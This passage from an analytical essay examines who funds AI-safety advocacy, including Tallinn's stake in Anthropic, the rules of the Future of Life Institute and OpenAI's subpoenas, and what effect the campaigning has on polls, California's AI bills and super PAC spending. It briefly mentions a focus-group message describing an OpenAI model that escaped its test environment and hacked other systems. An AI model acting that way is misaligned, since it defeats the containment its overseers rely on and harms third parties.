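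Some figures are also not payments. SFF publishes recommendations, which include Matching Pledges that a group may never claim, and Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 was a projection. Unless Weiss-Blatt removed every duplicate and unpaid sum, $2.88 billion overstates what the donors on her map have spent.

Other critics have produced much larger numbers. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post about press coverage of AI lobbying, quotes a New York Post story on a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. The story says a network centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. It puts donations to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations, including FLI, at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Much of the rest is probably Coefficient's spending on global health and other causes unrelated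 to AI. The blog post calls the Post's account deceptive.

For comparison, Coefficient Giving puts philanthropic spending on climate mitigation at $9–15 billion in 2023 alone. Coefficient wants more donors to fund AI safety, so it has a reason to choose a comparison that makes the field look small. Even so, Weiss-Blatt's total is less than a third of the lower figure.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

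In 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known version of this criticism. He blamed public hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups financed by billionaires close to effective altruism, as Fortune (2025) reports. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, told Fortune that the groups are far less united than Sacks suggests. An earlier version of Weiss-Blatt's own map had hundreds of entries, from university laboratories to blogs.

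The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is not affiliated with effective altruism or with longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a leading moral priority. This is a fair objection to treating the whole field as one movement, but it does not address the criticism about funding, because FLI's director Tallinn and effective altruism's largest donor, Moskovitz, have funded some of the same groups, including PauseAI.

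The Washington Post later investigated part of what Sacks describes. According to TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, Post reporter Nitasha Tiku found that FLI, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation were working with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligence. The newsletter, which borrowed Sacks's phrase for its headline, belongs to a podcast hosted by Jason Calacanis, who also presents a show with Sacks. Tiku's findings are good evidence of a paid media effort, but hiring influencers is common in advertising and does not show that the influencers disbelieve what they say.

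People who make this criticism often have concentrated funding too. Nathan Leamer, who is quoted in the New York Post story accusing the "doomers" of ignoring the risk that America will fall behind, runs Build American AI, an advocacy group affiliated with Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future's money came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

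Other critics think FLI is too friendly to the technology industry. InfluenceWatch summarises complaints from scientists who say that FLI neglects immediate harms such as job losses, and that its proposed limits on open-source models would protect the largest companies from competition. The philosopher Émile Torres accuses FLI of sharing the industry's dream of using AI to create an immortal, spacefaring species. These critics contradict Sacks about whose interests FLI serves, but both sides could be right that its donors have too much influence.

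### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, seeking information about their donors. The nonprofits included FLI, Encode, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. At the time, OpenAI was defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop it from restructuring its business.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode had filed a court brief supporting Musk's side, and Kwon said this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with Musk.

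The nonprofits called the subpoenas retaliation. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, denied that Musk funded the group. He said OpenAI had also demanded Encode's communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill the group was promoting at the time. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to about the restructuring.

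OpenAI had some reason to ask FLI about Musk, because he had paid for its first research grants, though that was a decade earlier. The demand about SB 53 is much harder to justify, since a state bill had little to do with Musk's claims. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great. OpenAI's motives remain unclear, but the breadth of its demands fits the nonprofits' account better than the explanation that it only wanted to know whether Musk was paying them.

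SFF had recommended grants to all four of the named groups, and its main funder owns part of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest rivals. SFF publishes its grants on its website, so OpenAI could have found this link to a different competitor's investor without a subpoena.

### What donors pay for, choose and cause

Sacks's charge combines three claims: that donors pay for the movement, that they choose its positions, and that the public would not worry about AI without these donors. A funding total like Weiss-Blatt's is relevant only to the first.

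Grant records and budgets can settle that question for individual groups, and the evidence is strong for several. Buterin's gift pays for nearly everything FLI does. SFF recommended more for PauseAI Global in one round than the group had spent in three years. The evidence is weaker for groups such as Encode that name several donors without giving amounts, and no grant record includes volunteers' unpaid work.

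To show that donors choose the positions of the groups they fund, a critic would need evidence of instructions, conditions attached to grants, or a group that changed its position after a donor objected. FLI's largest donor publicly criticised its turn to political campaigning, and FLI continued campaigning. PauseAI Global's chief executive signed a statement against Anthropic after applying for money from a fund whose two donors had both invested in the company. But some groups reportedly refused to sign the statement for fear of losing funding, so donors can affect what a group says without asking for anything.

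There is much better evidence that donors select groups for their existing views. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists priorities that Tallinn gives SFF's evaluators. They include several ways to restrict AI: certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, off-switches and committees with a veto. They also include more constructive aims, such as AI that assists human intelligence and new medical technology. Groups that already favour these measures are more likely to get money and grow. After several years, the movement's positions could come to resemble Tallinn's even if he never told anyone what to think.

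FLI's own programmes, such as its contest for media based on Aguirre's essay, give it more direct control. The evidence shows that general support from SFF influences which organisations survive, but not that it influences what they say.

Testing the claim that donor-funded campaigns raised public concern about AI would require comparing people who had seen the campaigns with similar people who had not. Counting grants can't provide that comparison, but international surveys allow a rough check. In Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 39% of Americans thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with 83% of people in China. Canadians (40%) and the Dutch (36%) were about as doubtful as Americans, so an explanation based mainly on American campaign money would also have to account for doubts in Canada and the Netherlands.

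Some of the most widely seen warnings have come from people paid by AI companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and posted a public warning that Fortune (2026) reports had more than 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million in two days. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a panic as people learned that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher.

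This is good evidence against the claim that people worry only because donors pay campaigners to frighten them, but it does not show that the campaigns had no effect. According to Fortune, Coxon's argument was much like earlier ones, but the political climate had changed. FLI's advertising may have helped to change it. But Sharma's post, which reached far fewer people, appeared in the same month that FLI launched its main advertising campaign, so several months of news about AI are also a possible cause. Views are also a weak measure of concern, since they count how often a post appeared on a screen, including the screens of people who thought it was nonsense.

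### Tallinn's shares in Anthropic

Dario Amodei approached Tallinn in early 2021 while seeking investors for his new company, Anthropic, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language article on how Anthropic made Tallinn a billionaire. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Anthropic was valued at $461 million that year, according to PitchBook data cited in Osmonbekov's *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (2026). After its first day on the stock market in November 2026, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press.

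*Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) puts Tallinn's stake in Anthropic at $18 billion but does not name a source. The stake would be about 1% of the company, which is plausible for someone who led the first funding round and whose percentage fell as later investors received shares. Its value would also be close to the $20 billion reported for Schmidt, another early backer. The $18 billion figure is an estimate, and it changes daily with the share price.

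Forbes.kz presents the investment as part of Tallinn's long support for AI safety. He has praised Anthropic for caring more about safety than its competitors, but has also said he was not sure that anyone, including Anthropic, should be doing such dangerous work. Moskovitz gives a similar reason for his own early investment. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes his statement to the New York Times that he and Cari Tuna invested "to promote safety". An investor could reasonably hope to strengthen the most careful company in a race, but the money also helps that company race. The reason is also hard to test, because someone who mainly wanted a profit could give it too.

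Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. No similar pledge by Tallinn for his Anthropic shares has turned up. The amount of his earlier five-year pledge depended on the price of ether, so a rise in Anthropic's share price did not increase it.

A pledge would reduce Tallinn's personal interest in the share price but would not remove the conflict, because charities expecting the money would have a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

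#### Whether the stake biases him

A 1% change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of an $18 billion stake by $180 million, more than three times what Tallinn gave away in 2024. With that much money involved, he could easily judge the company too kindly without noticing. He might find its promises more convincing than a rival's, prefer rules that it can easily meet, or be slower to support groups that attack it.

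*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the funding of AI safety groups, applies this worry to SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how well AI companies manage risk. It reports that Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder, that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects including its rating method, and that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. The essay compares Tallinn's funding of SaferAI to an early investor in a drug company paying the institute that evaluates the company's drug.

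The comparison is a good argument for disclosure but not evidence of biased ratings. The essay cites three downgrades as a sign that SaferAI's evaluations are not simply favorable. It also claims that Tallinn is an observer on Anthropic's board, which would let him follow its discussions without a vote. If he still has that role, he may have non-public information about a company that his grantees test as outsiders.

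SFF's rules require evaluators with ties to an applicant to stay out of decisions about it, but they don't cover a funder who owns part of a company that the applicant tests or criticises. One such applicant is METR, a model tester that Tallinn funds, though nothing suggests that he has tried to influence its results.

Tallinn's call for a moratorium is the best evidence that his advocacy isn't driven by his financial stake in Anthropic. Investors pay a high price for Anthropic's shares largely because they expect it to sell better models in the future, so a ban on training those models would probably cost Tallinn billions of dollars. He also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of an Anthropic model, which would be odd if he mainly wanted a higher share price.

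A freeze might help Anthropic if it were ahead when training stopped, because Tallinn would let companies keep using their current models, and the leader could stay ahead. Dina notes that the BBC's report on Tallinn's interview mentioned critics who see the industry's calls for rules as an attempt by the largest developers to protect their lead. That motive could explain support for mild rules that small companies struggle to meet, but it is a poor explanation for supporting a halt, because a company worth $1.75 trillion could not easily justify that price with products it was forbidden to improve.

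A more serious doubt is that the call has so far cost him very little. His shares would not lose much value unless a government acted on it, and few investors seem to expect that. His grants cost him money at once, but his roughly $1 million for PauseAI Global is less than 0.01% of $18 billion. Selling the shares and giving away the proceeds would be much stronger evidence. That he still held them in December 2026 shows little, because early investors usually cannot sell until some months after a company goes public.

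Tallinn's stake in Anthropic could also bias him against its competitors. He has funded groups that campaign against OpenAI, and damage to OpenAI could benefit Anthropic. But the record does not fit a simple plan to use advocacy groups to protect Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, where he is a board member, organised the November 2026 statement against Anthropic, and leaders of several groups he funds signed it.

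Other important safety donors have the same conflict. The nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures, which gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, invested in Anthropic's first two large rounds. Moskovitz expected to make billions from his Anthropic stake and had been an observer on the company's board. A campaign group that refused money from all of Anthropic's early investors would therefore have to turn down many of the field's largest donors. FLI is one of the few large funders whose money came from elsewhere.

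### The Future of Life Institute's rules on donors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) refuses money from large technology companies and AGI developers, and it gives donors no say in its policy positions. FLI names Tallinn as the only donor with a say, because he sits on the board that helps decide those positions.

FLI says Buterin's gift guarantees its independence, and his failure to stop its political turn supports this. But the gift also makes FLI less answerable to anyone else. A charity that depends on many donors loses income when enough of them disagree with it, while FLI can ignore nearly all of its critics as long as its related funds last. Its directors, including Tallinn, have the real control.

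Tallinn's shares do not break FLI's rule against company money, because the rule covers donations from companies and he is a person, who has given FLI only modest sums. But FLI presumably refuses company donations because a company might expect favourable treatment in return, or because FLI might hesitate to offend it. A director's $18 billion stake creates a much stronger interest than a $100,000 gift from Anthropic would, yet the rule forbids only the gift.

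The wording in FLI's FAQ is broader and rules out donations from all "AI companies", but it still doesn't cover individual shareholders. If Tallinn sold Anthropic shares and gave FLI the money, neither version of the rule would clearly prevent FLI from accepting it. PauseAI UK is stricter about large gifts and requires the donor to disclose any major financial interest in AI.

The main test of FLI's conflict-of-interest policy is whether Tallinn recuses himself when the board discusses Anthropic or a law that would affect the company. FLI does not mention this in its explanations of its funding and decisions.

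One good place to look for favouritism is FLI's AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices. Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the summer 2025 edition, though only a C+. Outside experts did the grading, which makes it less likely that Tallinn affected the result, but FLI chose the experts and designed the index.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also commented publicly on Anthropic. Its newsletter covered the backlash against the company's flotation, and Max Tegmark and Aguirre both signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Neither seems to have held back to protect the fortune of Tallinn, their fellow director. Outsiders could judge this more easily if FLI recorded when Tallinn takes part in decisions that affect Anthropic.

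FLI's rule also covers only donations, not investments. Lightcone, FLI's main source of income, did not list its securities for 2022 in enough detail to show whether they included technology companies. According to Dina, Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December 2026. If Lightcone owns a fund that tracks the index, FLI will then depend slightly on Anthropic's share price, even though it refuses Anthropic's donations.

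## Evidence on whether the campaigning changes opinion or law

Americans became warier of AI in 2026, the year FLI launched its largest advertising campaign. That year, Anthropic also limited access to a model that was unusually good at hacking, AI researchers resigned with public warnings, and data centres became an election issue. Comparing opinion before and after the campaign therefore cannot separate any effect it had from the effects of these other events.

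Independent polls leave little doubt that most Americans want stronger rules for AI. The next strongest evidence is that groups that FLI and SFF fund formally sponsored two California bills, one of which became law. The evidence is weaker that such laws provoked the AI industry into spending heavily on elections, and weaker still that a message about AI risk changes what people want the government to do. No public evidence shows whether FLI's advertisements changed anyone's mind.

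### Why the causes are hard to separate

People worry about AI for many reasons that do not depend on FLI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) cites a truck driver in Minnesota who says he fears losing his job to self-driving trucks. In a March poll, seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with shaping key races in November. FLI's advertisements are also partly about work, so a viewer they persuaded might give a pollster the same answer as a worker who had just read about layoffs.

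The timing does not suggest a large effect either. According to Gallup, attitudes to AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026. FLI's open letter calling for a pause came out shortly before the improvement began, so any alarm it caused did not stop attitudes from improving.

In February 2026, as FLI launched Protect What's Human, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. An AP-NORC poll in late September found 64%. The comparison is rough, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure. But Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September about whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life, and the answers hardly changed.

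A national poll could easily miss the campaign's effect, though. The campaign's first five states have about 9% of the US population, so if the advertisements had moved opinion there by five points, the national figure would have risen by less than half a point.

FLI could measure the effect by choosing at random which viewers see the advertisements first, then polling both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three percentage points, it would need about 4,200 people in each group, while many national polls have only 1,000 in total. It would also need to poll the same people again some months later to learn whether the effect lasted. No evaluation of any kind has been found for Protect What's Human or for the video creators FLI pays.

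### What independent polls find

The most reliable polls choose respondents at random from nearly the whole population instead of letting people volunteer. AP-NORC, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults this way on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view, while only 8% of all adults thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

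Most people still support regulation when the poll question mentions a trade-off. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In August, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 59% favored strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation.

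More people want to slow AI development than to stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, which offers Tallinn and FLI some encouragement. But when asked which danger worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A politician could satisfy many of the 52% with tougher penalties for misuse.

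These polls also measure agreement better than they measure how much people care. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Voters who see no difference between the parties have little reason to choose between them over AI.

### Polls by advocates and the effect of wording

Support for a halt was higher in FLI's own October 2025 poll, in which just under two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause on advanced AI until its developers had proved it safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

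The AI Policy Institute, which argues for regulation and has received SFF money, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. Of those surveyed, 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, and 8% preferred no regulation (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The poll is less reliable than AP-NORC's because its respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, although the institute weighted the results to resemble the electorate. Its findings on regulation are close to those of independent pollsters.

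Support for a ban depended heavily on which alternative the question offered. The proposed ban would stop companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of respondents chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% did. The same people answered both questions.

| Poll | Choice or proposal | Share for a pause, halt or ban |
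|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, including slowing down | 30% |

A campaigner could honestly quote the 63%, and an industry lobbyist the 21%. The 21% and 30% figures are more useful for predicting how voters would react to a real bill, because legislators can nearly always offer something milder than a ban. These figures do not mean that 70% or more would oppose a ban, since people who chose standards may still accept one if Congress passes it.

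The highest figures come from questions that ask people whether they agree with a statement, and some people will agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, which is close to what FLI's Statement on Superintelligence asks for. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that in September 2026 more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence completely.

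### Experiments on messages about AI risk

Some people change their minds after hearing the case for AI risk. Organisers of a public talk at Harvard, which included a conversation presenting both sides, surveyed the audience before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if developers went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less.

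This is weak evidence that an advertising campaign would change opinion. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and started from a very high estimate. No comparison group heard a different talk, and a survey taken just afterwards cannot show whether the change lasted. A one-minute advertisement also leaves far less time for an argument than a talk does.

A better-designed experiment had a less encouraging result. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that Menon and Zhang gave some adults information about the rapid development of AI models. These people expected automation somewhat sooner and became slightly more concerned about unemployment, but their policy preferences were essentially unchanged. The experiment tested information about how soon AI would arrive, without an emotional appeal or a proposed law, so a good advertisement might have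 more effect.

Other experiments suggest that campaigning can change opinion. Both fearful and hopeful messages about an AI catastrophe have increased support for regulation in surveys. But in experiments, political messages about automation have also made people less willing to join a campaign, even while moving their policy views in the intended direction. FLI needs people to act as well as agree, so attitude polls alone would be a poor test of its work.

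Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper co-written by people at the Seismic Foundation, argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that campaigners should talk about concrete harms. Seismic has experience working with influencers, but it also has a stake in the answer.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) supports a compromise between messages about present harms and messages about future catastrophes. In July and August 2026, Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened to messages. The story that worked with all four groups began with jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked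 others, and ended with future catastrophes. FLI's advertisements cover the first part of this story. Focus groups can help a campaign choose its wording, but they can't show whether that wording will change votes.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

The record is clearer for legislation than for opinion, because bills have named sponsors and supporters. California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm.

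In California, an outside group that helps draft a bill and promotes it can be its official sponsor. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security Project Action. SFF had recommended $420,000 for the Action Fund in the second half of 2023. If the money arrived that year, it was 58% of the Action Fund's revenue, so Tallinn's fund very probably helped pay for the work on the bill. Encode's $50,000 from SFF's 2024 round probably came too late to pay for that work.

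The legislature passed SB 1047 over the objections of OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. People outside the funded groups, such as Elon Musk, publicly supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing in his veto message that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts to advise him on what the state should do instead.

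Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Encode and Economic Security Project Action were again sponsors, along with the Secure AI Project. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It omits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement.

All three sponsors of SB 53 have some link to FLI or SFF money. FLI funded Encode in 2024, and its movement-building programme supports Economic Security Project's work in Sacramento, though that grant may have come after the bill passed. SFF's 2025 recommendations for Encode and the Secure AI Project probably came too late to pay for much of the campaign, but some of the Secure AI Project's Speculation Grant may have arrived in time.

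Wiener publicly named the groups as sponsors of both bills. Legislators have reason to credit their allies generously, but a sponsor has a recognised role in the process, so this is stronger evidence than thanks at a press conference. The funded groups helped both bills reach Newsom.

Why the governor signed the second bill is harder to explain. By then his own experts had recommended more transparency, Anthropic had endorsed the bill, and its requirements were lighter than those of the first. California might have passed a similar law without the sponsors, although someone else would have had to write it and find the votes. Most plausibly, donors' money paid for sustained advocacy and technical help, while the governor decided how strict the law would be.

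Lobbying records cannot settle the question. California requires organisations to report their total lobbying payments and the bills they worked on, but not how much they spent on each one. Even a full set of filings would not show how much the sponsors spent on SB 53 or which meetings changed a vote.

### The RAISE Act and the money against it

New York's RAISE Act led to a much more expensive fight. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Assemblymember Alex Bores, who co-wrote the law, became a target for Leading the Future when he ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

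Bores lost the Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, about as much as FLI planned to spend on all of Protect What's Human. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Public First, the network that Anthropic backs, spent about $15 million to support him.

The industry kept one author of the law out of Congress, but the result does not show that supporting AI safety loses votes. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The result was also poor for Public First's side, which spent nearly twice as much as its opponent and lost.

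#### Current totals

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of election spending, reports that the network's super PACs raised $80.8 million in the 2026 elections. They spent $37.3 million on races for 50 seats or candidates. According to Stan, the network had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. The rest may have paid for staff, polling and work by affiliated groups.

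Leading the Future itself gives a much higher total, announcing in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). One affiliate, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) that does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check the difference.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives an even larger figure of more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. This includes Anthropic's money for groups that want more regulation, so not all of it is spending against AI safety. Public First's network had spent $20.8 million on elections by July, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*.

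SFF recommended about $8.9 million over three years for groups in the strict count, less than a quarter of what Leading the Future's super PACs spent on candidates in one election cycle. The two sums are not directly comparable, because much of SFF's money pays for polling, drafting and meetings with officials.

#### Why the ratio says little about influence

Super PACs can build an impressive record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half its money was spent supporting candidates who lost.

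Leading the Future's early record has the same weakness. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. But in South Carolina's Senate race, two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, and her Democratic opponent won after calling her "Data Center Darline". The money may have hurt Graham by making the attack more believable.

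Groups that support safety can also outspend their opponents and lose. In Florida's 25th District, Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, more than three times what Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent on Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won by about five points. Neither result proves that money has no effect, because the losing candidates might have done worse without it.

Ratios of lobbying budgets are also hard to interpret. Large technology companies lobby on taxes, trade and government contracts as well as AI safety, so their totals overstate what they spend against a particular safety bill. A small group can have more influence than its budget suggests if it reaches legislators before they settle on a position. Heavy spending by opponents may also be a sign that they think they are losing.

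### Has the campaigning caused a backlash?

Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of Republicans who thought there was too little AI regulation rose from 53% to 58% between early 2026 and the summer. The share of Democrats rose from 77% to 80%. Each survey included only about 510 Republicans, so their five-point rise could be chance, but if campaigning had turned many Republican voters against AI rules, the surveys would probably have shown a fall.

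The first survey ran from 17 February to 20 March, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, so it began around the time FLI launched its advertisements. Its results do not rule out a backlash to earlier campaigns, such as the fight over SB 1047. A partisan gap already exists on some questions, including the speed of AI development, where AP-NORC found a 22-point difference. The gap is small on others. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

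There is better evidence that the industry has reacted to the campaigning. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs that aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Leading the Future's attack on Bores fits this description. Groups that campaign for state laws therefore helped create the conflict, at least in the sense that Bores could not have been attacked for writing the RAISE Act if it didn't exist.

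Quieter campaigning might not have kept the industry's money out of politics. Leading the Future's donors had commercial reasons to spend anyway, and the group launched in August 2025, about six months before FLI's Protect What's Human campaign, so FLI's advertisements cannot have caused it. Public First formed in response to Leading the Future, and the two spent millions against each other. Buterin's warning about "big money pools" fits this wider contest better than it fits FLI's campaign.

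The industry's networks became more cautious as the election approached. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

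A backlash among officials would be harder to detect. Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" shows that some hostility reached the White House. But Trump's stated reason for opposing a slowdown is competition with China, and he could hold that view even if no one had campaigned for a pause.
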